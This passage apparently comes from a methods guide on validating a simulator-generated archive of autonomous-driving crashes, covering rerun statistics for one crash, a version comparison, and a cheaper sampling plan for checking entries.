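| Cell consistency | 2 of 30 (1–22%) |
| Where the other runs landed | 18 at speeds of 0.5–0.6 and 10 at 0.4–0.5, all with offsets of 0.3–0.4 |
| Mean damage | 0.44 (0.40–0.48); worst run 0.66 |
| Second simulator | 24 of 30 crashed (61–92%) |
| Repeated searches | four of five found a similar crash |
| Agent 3.2, same 30 seeds | 3 of 30 crashed (2–27%) |

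The crash recurs in almost every rerun, but it is usually slower and less severe than the archive shows. The team should move it to the cell for speeds of 0.5 to 0.6, where 60% of the reruns landed (41–77%), and report its damage as 0.44. The replays suggest that something in the random draw of seed 7 makes the impact harder, so the original log is worth keeping as a record of one fast crash.

Version 3.2 crashes much less often, and the two intervals are too far apart for luck to explain the difference. It still crashed three times, so calling it fixed would be wrong. The team should check the logs from those crashes before deciding whether the same fault remains or the new version has a different one.

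Reproducing the crash in the second simulator adds some confidence that it does not depend on a quirk of CARLA. The lower rate there, 80% against 100%, could come from a difference in braking or tire grip.

### When full reruns cost too much

Not counting the search, this one entry took 95 runs, or about eight hours on one machine at five minutes per run. Doing the same for all 100 crashes would take 33 days. A team can reasonably object that this time would be better used to search for new failures or fix known ones.

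It does not have to check every entry equally, as long as the report says which entries it checked. A cheaper check could go as follows:

1. Compare the stored scenarios, without running anything. Entries with nearly the same starting position, speed and cut-in time, or with a recent common ancestor in the search, may be copies of one crash.
2. Draw 20 entries at random from the whole archive and rerun each ten times. This takes 200 runs.
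3. Rerun the ten entries with the highest recorded damage 30 times each, which takes 300 runs.
4. Mark every other entry as "seen once".

The 500 runs take about 42 hours on one machine, or under three hours on 16 simulators.

Readers can use the random sample to judge how far to trust the archive as a whole. If 14 of the 20 crashes recur in at least half of their reruns, the estimate for the archive is 70%, with an interval of roughly 46% to 88%. That is imprecise, but it rules out nearly everything in the archive being a fluke. This estimate must exclude the ten most severe entries unless the random draw picks them, because selecting entries for high scores makes those scores unusually likely to be overstated.

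Their reruns have a different purpose, to get the order of repairs right. Some of the ten will probably drop well down the list, and an unchecked entry might then belong among the ten worst. The team can keep checking entries down the list until the next recorded score is lower than the tenth-highest score among the checked entries. It can usually stop there, because an elite's recorded score is much more often too high than too low.

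The same sampling makes comparisons between search methods fairer. Suppose method A fills 80 cells and method B fills 60, but only 8 of 20 sampled crashes from A recur in at least half of their reruns, against 14 of 20 from B. The estimated number of crashes that recur this often is then 32 for A and 42 for B, which reverses the order. However, the intervals (15 to 51 and 27 to 53) overlap so much that the team would have to sample more entries from both archives, and repeat both searches, before saying that either method is better.

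A random sample is poor at finding duplicates, however. With 20 entries out of 100, both members of any given pair of copies end up in the sample only 4% of the time. That is why the comparison of scenarios comes first. It can only flag possible copies, because a small change in a cut-in can produce a different crash, so the team should rerun the flagged groups before it merges them. If it has no time for that, it can still publish the archive, and say "100 filled cells, of which we checked 30" instead of "100 kinds of crash". (The number checked will be a little lower if the random sample includes some of the ten most severe entries.)

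Before the first rerun, the team should decide what result would lead it to check more crashes. For example, it might rerun the whole archive if fewer than half of the sampled crashes recur. Without such a rule, it will be tempted to keep drawing samples until one looks good.
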